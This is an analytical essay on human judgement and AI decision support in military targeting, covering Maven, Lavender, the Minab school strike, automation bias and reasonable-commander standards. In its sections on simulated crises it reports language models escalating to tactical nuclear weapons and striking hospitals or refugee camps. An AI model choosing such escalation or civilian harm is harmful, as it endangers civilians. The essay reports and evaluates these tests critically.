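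Even with a clear aim, automation is risky when the data are poor, because the machine can attack the wrong targets. A system ordered to destroy rocket launchers, for example, may attack drainpipes if it can't tell the two apart.

Goldfarb and Lindsay also argue that human judgement becomes more valuable as prediction becomes easier, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. If a headquarters can forecast the effects of 200 strikes a day instead of 20, somebody has to make 200 judgements a day about what those effects are worth. They therefore expect AI to make people more important in war. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they add that war may not supply the good data and clear judgement that AI needs.

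However, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb find that prediction and judgement complement each other only as long as judgement isn't too difficult. For example, a commander who has no idea how much a village's goodwill matters may gain little from a more precise forecast of losing it.

Judgement can also become more valuable even if there is no more of it. A commander with ten hours a day to consider strikes can spend 30 minutes on each of 20 forecasts, but only three minutes on each of 200. Her army could train more commanders or let the existing ones judge less carefully.

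### A duty to improve forecasts

Chapa gives a good moral reason for having specialists work on prediction. In his example, a commander can achieve a justified objective in two ways. She has good reason to believe that course A will kill 10 civilians and course B will kill 100. The objective is worth 10 deaths but not 100, so she chooses A. For reasons she could not have discovered from her evidence, the two figures are the wrong way round, and A kills 100 civilians. Choosing A was right on the evidence but wrong on the facts, and choosing B would have been the reverse.

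The commander set a sensible limit and kept to it, yet her choice killed 90 more people than the alternative would have. Her values were not at fault, and a wiser commander with the same reports would have made the same choice. Only better evidence could have saved those people. Chapa argues that armed forces have a duty to improve their commanders' evidence where they can, long before an attack. Analysts can do much of this work without deciding how many deaths any objective is worth.

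Chapa is particularly concerned with deep learning, in which software learns patterns from examples and even its developers can't predict exactly what it will produce. He wants armed forces to make such software easier to understand and to teach commanders how it works. He says a commander can use a laser-guided missile without understanding optics, but she needs to know something about how a neural network works to recognise when it is likely to fail. This seems right, but it means she can't leave prediction entirely to specialists.

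### How much evidence is enough

One objection to separating analysis from judgement is that analysts have to decide when they have enough evidence. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) pointed out that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Before setting off the first atomic bomb, the Manhattan Project scientists had to accept that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and Rudner wondered how sure they had needed to be.

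Military analysts face the same problem. A team that uses phone records to identify enemy fighters in a district, for example, can flag everyone whose records look fairly suspicious or only those whose records look very suspicious.

| Cut-off | People flagged | Correctly | Wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Stricter | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Difference | 40 | 23 | 17 |

The stricter cut-off misses 23 more fighters and wrongly flags 17 fewer people. The looser cut-off is better if wrongly flagging someone is as bad as missing a fighter, but the stricter one is better if it is more than about 1.35 times as bad (23 ÷ 17). The phone records can't show how bad each mistake is, so an analyst who picks a cut-off without consulting anyone makes a moral choice on the commander's behalf.

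An overall accuracy figure can hide this choice. The looser list is 80 per cent accurate, but that figure averages two groups. Of the 60 people who also meet the stricter standard, 95 per cent are fighters, compared with only about 58 per cent of the other 40. A commander who would accept a list that is 80 per cent accurate might refuse to attack someone who is about 58 per cent likely to be a fighter.

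The American collateral damage estimate includes a similar cut-off. At its first three levels, the boundary around a target lies where the chance of a serious wound falls to 10 per cent. If 30 people stood just outside that boundary, each with an 8 per cent chance of a serious wound, two or three would be seriously wounded on average, yet the analyst could still rate the strike "low". The choice of 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent depended on how much danger to civilians seemed acceptable as well as on how bombs explode.

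The seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius was more open about such choices. *De iure belli ac pacis* advises that when there is doubt on both sides of a grave question, one should take the safer course, and so refrain from war. Grotius also leaves the weighing of foreseen but unintended harm to "a prudent judgement", but he says which way to lean in cases of doubt. Readers who disagree with his rules can still see which mistake he was more anxious to avoid.

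### Returning the choice to the commander

The natural reply to Rudner is that analysts should report probabilities and let the commander choose the cut-off. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used the example of a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor vaccinating children should want more certainty than a vet vaccinating pet monkeys. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe can't serve both well, but she can give both the same probability and let each decide what to do.

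Similarly, one officer might want the list of suspected fighters to plan strikes, and another to decide whose phones to monitor. The second officer could reasonably include the 40 doubtful people even if the first should not. If the analysts attach a probability to each name, both officers can use the same list.

This is good practice, but Rudner had already answered that reporting a probability means accepting another hypothesis, namely that the probability is what the scientist says it is. Jeffrey replied that scientists don't have to accept that hypothesis either. He conceded that the objection was weighty and that the difficulties with his view might be fatal to it.

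An analyst who reports a 58 per cent probability after an hour's work has decided that an hour was enough. Another hour might have changed the figure to 30 or 90 per cent. Whether to spend that hour depends partly on what will happen to the man being assessed if the analyst is wrong.

She could instead report a range, such as 40 to 75 per cent. This gives the commander a better idea of how uncertain the estimate is, but the analyst still has to decide which possibilities are too unlikely to include. Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, explains that probabilities always depend on personal judgement. This is clearest with "initial probabilities", which are estimates of how likely something is before the new evidence arrives.

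For example, suppose a certain pattern of calls appears in the records of 90 per cent of fighters and 10 per cent of other men. If half the men in the district are fighters, a man with this pattern is 90 per cent likely to be one. If only a tenth are fighters, he is 50 per cent likely to be one. The analyst's range depends on which estimates of the number of fighters she takes seriously.

The philosopher Katie Steele thinks critics were right to find fault with Rudner's argument, but that it can be repaired. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, she concludes that science advisers can't avoid value judgements, for practical reasons. One such reason might be the reporting form they have to use. If a headquarters accepts only "low", "medium" or "high" confidence, an analyst who is 58 per cent sure has to choose one, and she can hardly choose well without considering what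 the commander will do when he reads it.

Analysts can disclose the choices they make, such as the assumptions behind a damage estimate, but a commander has time to consider only a few of them. Reviewing every one would amount to doing the analyst's job, and disclosure would achieve little if she approved them unread. The best compromise is probably for her to set the few cut-offs that matter most, such as how sure analysts must be before they call someone a fighter, and to have another expert check the other choices.

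### Who frames the options

A staff can also influence a decision through the options it presents. Imagine that rockets fired from a town will kill 100 people in villages across the border unless someone stops them. The staff offers the commander three options: shelling the town, which will kill 200 civilians; air strikes, which will kill 60; and doing nothing. Either attack will stop the rockets.

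The staff hasn't mentioned that the army could move the villagers out of range for two weeks, by which time the enemy will have run out of rockets, so air strikes look like the moderate choice. Nobody has lied or miscounted, and the staff may simply have thought of evacuation as a job for the civil authorities.

The measured effect of air strikes also depends on the baseline. Compared with shelling, they spare 140 civilians. Compared with doing nothing, they kill 60 people and save 100. Compared with evacuation, they kill 60 people and save nobody.

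The staff's influence begins even earlier, with the choice of questions. Goldfarb and Lindsay recognise that people have to decide which data to collect and which predictions to make. An analyst asked whether a bomb will destroy the workshop may correctly answer that it is 95 per cent likely to, without considering whether the enemy would soon replace the workshop. Choosing the question requires some idea of what matters, so some judgement has to come before the prediction.

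Commanders can reject an option they dislike, as President Clinton did when he took Osama bin Laden's tannery off the target list in 1998. But a commander can't consider an option her staff left out unless she thinks of it herself.

One remedy is to have rival teams frame the decision, which resembles Vitoria's advice to hear the opponents of a war. One team could make the case for an attack while the other looked for the best alternative. In the example, the second team would have had good reason to think of evacuation.

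Rival teams can still miss the same option if they come from the same headquarters and have the same training. Somebody also has to choose their members and decide how far the second team may depart from official policy. Even if both teams work well, they may disagree about whether emptying the villages for two weeks is a minor inconvenience or a victory for the enemy. More forecasting might help the commander predict how the enemy would exploit the evacuation, but she would still have to judge how many lives it is worth losing to avoid an evacuation.

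### Noticing what matters

Practical wisdom, or prudence, also includes noticing which facts matter. If someone else sorts the facts first, the commander may never see a fact that would have changed her mind.

For example, a drone operator reports six men digging beside a road at dusk. Insurgents have been burying bombs there, so the report looks alarming. But the operator doesn't mention that the hole is about two metres long, or that a group of women is waiting quietly nearby. An officer who knew the area might have realised from these details that the men were digging a grave. The operator left out the women because he didn't think they mattered. Attaching a probability to his report wouldn't correct that mistake, because he would leave the same details out of his estimate.

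Goldfarb and Lindsay could fairly call this a failure of prediction, since the operator didn't correctly identify what the men were doing. But if it is one, prediction sometimes requires the kind of perception that Aquinas considers part of prudence, so it can't all be technical work finished before judgement begins.

War Room (2025), an online journal of the US Army War College, describes how people present expert intuition as an advantage over AI and a reason to keep human control over lethal decisions. Experts sometimes notice things they couldn't have listed in advance. But an officer who has lost friends to roadside bombs may also intuitively suspect innocent people of planting them. Her intuition is unlikely to improve unless somebody tells her which of her earlier suspicions were right.

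The objection also applies to some kinds of analysis much more than others. A commander can lose a great deal when an analyst reduces a street full of people to a count of "military-aged males", but she loses very little when he reduces a convoy's fuel needs to a single number.

She could watch the video and question the operator herself, but only for a few decisions a day. For the others, people further down the chain of command have to notice what matters, so they need some prudence too. Valpiani quotes the military ethicist Martin Cook, who says that military education borrows Aristotle's ideas about character but largely neglects practical wisdom and the reasons behind the behaviour it expects. Analysts who have learned only the rules may struggle to recognise a case that the rules don't fit.

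Goldfarb and Lindsay reach a similar conclusion about training, since they expect junior personnel to assess whether the data behind a prediction are reliable and to make value judgements about how automated systems can advance the mission. Better training would make errors like the operator's less common, but the need for it supports much of the objection. An army can still divide the work between analysts and commanders, but the analysts must do some of the moral thinking.

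### Delegating to a person or to a rule

Since some judgement passes to whoever does the analysis, it matters whether a person or a procedure does it. Aquinas says a ruler moves his subjects differently from how people move objects and animals. Things without reason or free will don't control their own actions, so whether they go right depends on whoever moves them. Subjects obey by their own free choice, and therefore need some prudence to obey well. In *Of The Acts Commanded By The Will*, another part of the *Summa*, he adds that commanding means directing someone by reason, so animals without reason can't command.

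As in mission command, a battalion commander who finds a refugee family sleeping in the workshop can see that her order to destroy it no longer makes sense. Vitoria gives even ordinary soldiers some responsibility of this kind. He thinks they may usually trust their superiors about whether a war is just, but must not fight if they are convinced it is unjust, even on the prince's orders.

A person has to notice the family and decide whether the casualty threshold should apply. If the threshold leads to the right decision, it does so because someone chose a suitable number and someone else was right to use it in this case.

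Using a rule means exercising judgement earlier. Goldfarb and Lindsay explain that if a commander can specify in advance exactly when to take an action, one act of judgement can govern many cases. They compare this with medicine, where some diagnoses lead directly to a treatment, while the right treatment for diabetes or depression depends much more on the patient. Rules also concentrate decisions at the top of an organisation, whereas complex cases require more people throughout it to use their own judgement.

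People don't always do better than rules, because they can make exceptions when they shouldn't. Suppose a headquarters makes 400 similar decisions, and its rule is right in all but the exceptional cases. An officer who may depart from the rule does so correctly in three quarters of the exceptional cases, but wrongly in 5 per cent of the ordinary ones.

| Exceptional cases | Mistakes if everyone follows the rule | Mistakes if the officer decides |
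|---|---|---|
| 20 of 400 | 20 | 5 missed + 19 wrong departures = 24 |
| 60 of 400 | 60 | 15 missed + 17 wrong departures = 32 |

The rule makes slightly fewer mistakes than the officer when exceptions are rare, but many more when they are common. If some mistakes kill more people than others, headquarters should compare expected deaths instead of the number of mistakes.

An enemy can make exceptions more common. Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever adversary will try to change the problem. If the enemy learns that the rule treats lorries on the road at night as military, it can move its rockets by day in bread vans. The lorries still on the road at night will then mostly belong to civilians, and strikes based on a rule that worked well last month may start to kill them.

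Software that learns from data may handle some cases that no one described in advance, so it is more flexible than a fixed threshold. But prudence in Aquinas's sense also requires understanding the purpose of an order and being able to govern one's own actions. If a system lacks these abilities, its users are delegating to a tool, however good its predictions are.

Armed forces may also change their procedures to suit the software. Lindsay (2023) expects those that adopt AI to use more institutionalised processes so that automated decision systems can work. Standard forms and categories would make the data easier for a machine to use, but they could remove unusual details, such as the women waiting beside the grave. A commander who relies on a rule should therefore authorise someone who can see the original evidence to stop the rule from being applied. Any exceptions the rule has missed will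 be among the cases that look ordinary, so she should also have a random sample of those cases checked.

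## Handing parts of the decision to AI systems

Armed forces now give software much of the work that analysts and staff officers do between collecting data and approving a strike. Most of this software is decision support, which sorts data, makes forecasts or recommends actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. That person may have little to decide if the software has selected what she sees and she has no time to check it.

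### What armies delegate now

The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting and planning program. It combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence, identifies possible targets, and presents the results to planners. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that a US Army corps using Maven needed twenty people to perform about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 support staff. Ukraine uses programs such as Delta to combine battlefield reports and recommend actions.

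Armies also want software to compare courses of action. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, an American project to draft plans and orders and test different plans in automated war games. It uses language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text. Language models are also used in targeting. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, a model made by Anthropic, does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

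In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) considers a further stage of delegation, in which "agents" built around language models choose their own steps towards a goal. A commander might tell an agent that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and ask which one. The agent could decide which cameras to redirect, which of two conflicting reports to trust, and when it had enough evidence. Davidovic admits that it is unclear how far armies have got with such agents, but the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 sets out plans to use them for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Davidovic argues that a commander who receives only the agent's answer can't exercise effective judgement over the steps that produced it.

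### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. That is about one every 86 seconds. Staff had worked on the list beforehand, so that rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target, but the number of targets gives an idea of how much they had to check.

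One of the first day's strikes, on 28 February 2026, hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* in The Straits Times.

American officials have said little about it on the record. President Trump blamed Iran. More than 120 days after the strike, Associated Press (2026) reported that his administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. In October a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing, while unnamed sources said senior officials meant to hold the report until after the midterm elections. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI helped staff process vast amounts of information during the campaign and that people kept the final authority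 over what to attack and when.

Press accounts go much further, but they rely heavily on anonymous officials. In March, The Washington Post (2026) attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises Bloomberg's later reconstruction of the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images showed that it had since gained its own walls, entrances and playground. An analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

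Bloomberg's sources also blamed heavy reliance on AI. According to Hindustan Times, they said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. After the attack, the company built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag what human reviewers may have missed.

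CNN's sources gave a different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if they concern different programs or different people. Better software might have saved the school if staff were waiting for a warning that never came, but not if they ignored the warnings they had.

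EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school site as a target. This needs better confirmation, and the recommendation might only have repeated the old database entry. Retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision, and The New Indian Express points out that press accounts so far don't show that software ordered the attack by itself.

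The evidence for an outdated record is therefore much stronger than the evidence about what Maven contributed. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a failure of fundamental targeting standards, because the first images a targeter receives are only the start of the work. On his account, people skipped an ordinary check. They may have thought they could skip it partly because they relied on Maven.

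### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army was using a program called Lavender to mark suspected members of armed groups in Gaza. Its anonymous sources said officers often acted as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army had adopted it after a sample check found it about 90 per cent accurate. If both figures were right, Lavender would have marked about 3,700 people wrongly.

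The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they say the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. This would mean the program was more under commanders' control, but not necessarily that the strikes were more careful. As with any list of suspected fighters, somebody had to choose a cut-off and so decide how many innocent people the army would risk marking. An officer who only confirms that a target is male doesn't reconsider that choice.

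### The case for machine forecasts

Renic observes that AI seems especially suited to assessing two conditions of just war, the reasonable prospect of success and the probability of escalation. Both require estimating probabilities, which people have done badly. Governments have repeatedly overrated their chances of victory, and some have gone to war out of revenge, fear or frustration. Software can search far more reports than a staff can read, and it does not act out of anger or grievance. Holmes and Wheeler, whom Renic cites, hope that combining its analysis with human empathy could help leaders in a nuclear crisis avoid a war that neither side wants.

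A program wouldn't have to forecast exceptionally well to improve on an overconfident staff. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a staff gives each of 100 operations a 90 per cent chance of success, and 60 succeed. The staff's score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. A program that has learned only that 60 per cent of such operations succeed, and forecasts 60 per cent every time, scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The program's forecasts don't distinguish good plans from bad ones, but they give the commander a better idea of the risk she is taking.

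This works for convoys and river crossings, which armies attempt often. Whole wars are rarer and differ more from one another, so a program has much less to learn from.

### Renic's objection

Renic argues that the lack of a universal measure of military success adds to the difficulty posed by the scarcity of past wars. Success depends on what a country is fighting for, as in Ukraine, so a pattern drawn from wars with other aims may not apply. He also expects software to favour things that armies can count, such as equipment and money, over morale, will and luck.

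He cites the Russian invasion of 2022 as an example of human misjudgement, because Western and Russian experts widely expected Ukraine to collapse quickly. But a program that compared the two armies' equipment would probably have made the same mistake. An AI forecast is most useful when the AI and the staff make mistakes for different reasons, and they may not do so if both rely on the same reports.

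Renic's deeper worry is that accurate forecasts will distract governments from the right questions. If software gives leaders a percentage, they may treat it as the decision. In 2011 a good program would have correctly predicted NATO's quick victory in Libya, but that forecast would not have covered whether the country would hold together afterwards. What peace is worth fighting for, and how much harm it would justify, are moral and political questions, and he thinks leaders need to keep deliberating about them to develop the wisdom that war requires.

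He also fears "action bias", the tendency to prefer acting to doing nothing. Goalkeepers facing a penalty tend to dive even when they might do better to stay still. A leader whose screen always shows another feasible strike may be similarly inclined to act.

This argument is persuasive against a program that gives a single figure for "success". It is less persuasive against narrower forecasts, such as the chance that a capital will fall within thirty days, which ministers could request after deciding what they want to achieve. Ministers also neglected the aftermath in Libya even though they were not using AI. Renic relies mostly on historical analogies, especially Vietnam, and nobody has yet shown by experiment that leaders with machine forecasts deliberate less well about war. Still, he sensibly advises governments to leave time for deliberation and to test for the points at which people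 can no longer question or override the system.

### Simulated crises

Researchers have tested whether language models' lack of anger makes them restrained. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues ran simulated crises with five models, using one model to play all eight fictional nations in each run. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

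In a study of newer models published in 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play out 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was restrained when a game had no fixed end, but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

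These results are evidence against the hope that a machine will be calm in a crisis because it can't panic, but they don't show that it would be more dangerous than a president. No real cities are at stake in a game, and a game about nuclear crises may itself imply that players are expected to use nuclear weapons. Unless people play the same scenarios, nobody can tell whether they would do better.

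Drinkall adapted Rivera's method to study civilian harm. In each of 90 simulations, a single model played six nations in a 14-turn air war. Each nation took up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, five of which were attacks on plainly civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes |
|---|---|---|
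| LLaMA-3.1 | about two thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about one third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one sixth | 0.90 |

The nations could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, and choosing at random would have produced about 42 strikes on civilian targets. The models therefore avoided such targets most of the time. But no deliberate attack on a refugee camp is acceptable, however well a model performs otherwise.

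Drinkall also scored the expected deaths from each attack on a civilian or dual-use target (one with both civilian and military uses, such as a bridge). The average score rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A model that seems cautious when asked a single question may therefore become less cautious as a crisis continues.

Half of the 30 actions were military strikes, and Drinkall acknowledges that this may have encouraged aggression. The death scores come from a few historical cases, the study did not compare the models with humans, and the models were public versions that have since been replaced. The study gives armies a good reason to test a model before buying it, since models given identical instructions can differ greatly in the harm they accept. It can't predict how many civilians a headquarters would kill when advised by a model, because officers could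 reject the advice.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

Whether officers would reject bad advice depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public, all 25 or younger with some university education, from a survey in nine countries.

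Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They could then change their answer, usually after receiving advice from either an AI or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random. The main comparison covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to work out the correct answer.

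| Share of rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to follow wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Since the advice was often right, these shares understate how often bad advice misled people. In a separate analysis of only the rounds with wrong advice, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following it, and the public 18.2 per cent.

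The high figures for rejecting good advice look doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four ninths of them, would produce only about 524 rounds with advice, and the analysis includes 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer. A cadet who was already right and kept that answer would then count as rejecting correct advice.

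The finding about wrong advice is more secure, and it suggests that over-reliance isn't inevitable. It doesn't show that training caused the difference, since the cadets chose a military career and the public survey dates from 2022. The task was also much easier than command, because each aircraft was either friendly or hostile, while a commander judging whether eight deaths are excessive can't look up the answer.

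Participants in the experiment gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An officer reviewing a list of targets from Maven sees the machine's suggestion first, so she has no earlier judgement to compare with it. Over-reliance may therefore be more common in a headquarters than in the experiment.

Distrust of automated systems can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

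### Turning proportionality into a score

Some researchers want software to help weigh harm as well as identify targets. In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) simulate an officer and an AI assessing a cyberattack on an air-defence network in a coastal city. The attack would blind the network for an hour but might cut hospital data links.

The model assigns numbers between 0 and 1 to qualities such as trust and uncertainty, and equations change them over time. For example, it calculates how quickly authority passes to the AI as follows:

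change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

Starting values of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35 give a result of 0.18, so the AI gains authority at first, then loses it when trust collapses. The proportionality score, which sets military advantage against civilian harm, is positive for only 44 per cent of the hour, so the simulated team has to delay, replan or abandon the attack.

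Caution is a reasonable result here, but the score is a poor guide to proportionality. Military advantage in the model depends partly on how much authority the AI has, so the attack loses value when the officer takes back control, even though blinding the network would be worth the same whoever made the decision. No officers took part, and the starting values are assumptions. A simulation like this can help designers see how their assumptions interact, but a commander who saw "44 per cent" on a screen might mistake it for a measurement.

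### Losing the ability to check

The deskilling argument concerns the long-term effects of relying on such tools. Checking a target folder takes much the same skill as preparing one, which people acquire by doing the work and learning how it turned out. This is why Aquinas counts memory among the parts of prudence. If software does the work, the officers who learned by practice will eventually be replaced by officers who lack that experience. The new officers will still have the authority to overrule the software but may not know when they should.

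More accurate software can make this worse. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors, so four wrong targets get through. If better software halves the errors to ten, but the reviewers lose practice because they seldom find one and now catch only 30 per cent, seven get through. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that supports part of this. It found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

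The best direct evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors in Poland who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before they started using AI and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, but it suggests that even experts can lose skill within months.

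A commander who can't judge proportionality herself can't tell whether the software's answer is a good one, because she has no independent measure to check it against. Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Few soldiers can navigate by the stars, for example, but an army with reliable instruments seldom needs them to, and a navigator can test those instruments against a known position.

Armies can limit the damage. Reviewers could record their own verdict before seeing the machine's, as the participants in the West Point experiment did. Headquarters could plant known errors among the targets, much as airports add images of weapons to baggage scans, and tell reviewers which ones they missed. Software could also give officers hundreds of practice cases, far more than most would meet in a career. All of this takes time, which armies hope to save by using AI.

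### The proposed limits

The encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* sets out its criteria for AI in war in paragraphs 198 to 200. The criteria are moral teaching addressed to the consciences of leaders, officers and engineers, and no government has to follow them. They can therefore be stricter than a treaty that rival powers have to sign.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, binds American forces. It requires designs for autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every attack, and what counts as appropriate varies with the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must review some weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review if the military need is urgent. Kahn and colleagues still cited the 2023 text as American policy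 in May 2026.

Governments are negotiating on autonomous weapons in Geneva under a United Nations convention on conventional arms. Their drafts call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and a version from May 2025 would also have states take measures against automation bias. The drafts are more specific than the directive's "appropriate levels", but they are not yet binding. The negotiators work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. They are due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

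The directive and the Geneva talks are mainly about weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. A person approves Maven's recommendations, so a strike like the one on Minab could satisfy a requirement for human judgement when the weapon is used, even if everyone relied on a wrong database entry. Davidovic similarly objects that existing proposals concentrate on human judgement at or before the deployment of a weapon, while agents take over interpretation much earlier. She considers banning the use of language-model agents to combine battlefield data and manage battles, but rejects a ban as unrealistic.

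A more modest limit would cap strikes at the number of targets people can check. Suppose someone must verify each target from recent evidence before seeing the software's recommendation, and this takes half an hour. Forty analysts working ten hours each could verify 800 targets in a day. A commander who wanted to strike 1,000 would have to find ten more analysts or leave 200 targets for the next day.

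## Holding the commander responsible

Even when analysts check every target, some strikes will kill the wrong people, and someone will have to judge afterwards whether the commander decided well. The reviewer will know how the strike ended, which the commander did not know when deciding, and may find that staff and software did much of the reasoning. The main legal test, the reasonable commander standard, compares the decision with what a reasonable, well-informed commander would have decided in the same circumstances.

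### The burning of Finnmark

In late 1944 General Lothar Rendulic's German army retreated from Finland into Finnmark, in the far north of Norway. His troops removed most of the population and destroyed the houses, roads, bridges and ports to keep the Soviet forces he expected to follow from using them. The Soviets did not follow as far as he had expected. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg later tried him for wanton destruction, among other crimes. The law allowed an army to destroy enemy property only if the necessities of war urgently required it.

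In the judgment reproduced in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949), the judges accepted that in retrospect the destruction may well have been unnecessary, but held that they had to consider the situation as it appeared to Rendulic. The Soviets had excellent troops, two or three land routes, and ships that could land men behind him. He had just lost his four best divisions, about half his strength, and the cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. The judges decided that he could honestly have thought the destruction urgently necessary, so even if he was mistaken, he had committed no crime. They acquitted him on this charge and convicted him on others.

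The judges refer to "honest judgment" without making clear whether honesty is enough. A general who burns villages because he sincerely believes everyone in them is a spy is honest but not reasonable. Elsewhere in the same passage, the judges apply a stricter test by asking whether the facts could justify the action once a commander had considered all the factors and possibilities.

It is also doubtful whether Rendulic passed either test. A trial transcript from the Nuremberg Trials Project records the argument against him that he could also learn about Soviet movements from spies, prisoners and intercepted radio messages. One of his own corps commanders had testified that the destruction was plainly unnecessary. In another part of the transcript, a witness says the army had not destroyed Finnmark on its own initiative, and the questioner asks whether it acted on a direct order from Hitler.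 If it did, the tribunal may have credited Rendulic with a judgement he never made, even if a commander could reasonably have reached the same decision.

### What a reasonable commander would do

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks in 1999. Many people asked the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) to investigate the alliance's leaders, and she appointed a committee to advise her. The committee asked whether the law was clear enough to support a prosecution and whether credible information tended to show that individuals had committed crimes.

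The ICTY committee estimated that about 500 civilians had died in a campaign that used 23,614 bombs and missiles. It proposed that the "reasonable military commander" should decide how much weight to give military advantage and civilian harm. The committee admitted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh them differently, and that commanders would sometimes disagree. It still expected reasonable commanders to agree in many cases that harm was clearly disproportionate. Officers' answers varied widely in the later experiment by Statman and his colleagues, so the standard probably identifies a range of acceptable decisions rather than a single correct one.

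In 2000 the committee recommended no investigations, but this is weak evidence that NATO's commanders decided well. The committee relied entirely on documents, including many NATO press statements, and NATO answered its specific questions only in general terms. In one incident, a bomb aimed at a railway bridge hit a passenger train. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the bridge, and it also hit the train. At least ten people died. The committee's members disagreed about whether the second attack was reckless, but all agreed not to recommend an investigation.

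In 2003 the tribunal's judges gave a more precise test in the case of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. According to the ICTY's summary, the judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. A commander who ignored his reports would fail this test, even if he was honest.

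The judges applied it to an attack in June 1993, when mortar shells hit a crowd of about 200 people at a football match. They accepted that soldiers were in the crowd, but found that anyone attacking a crowd that large, with many children in it, should have expected excessive civilian harm. A majority convicted Galić of crimes including a campaign of violence meant to terrorise civilians, and one judge partly dissented.

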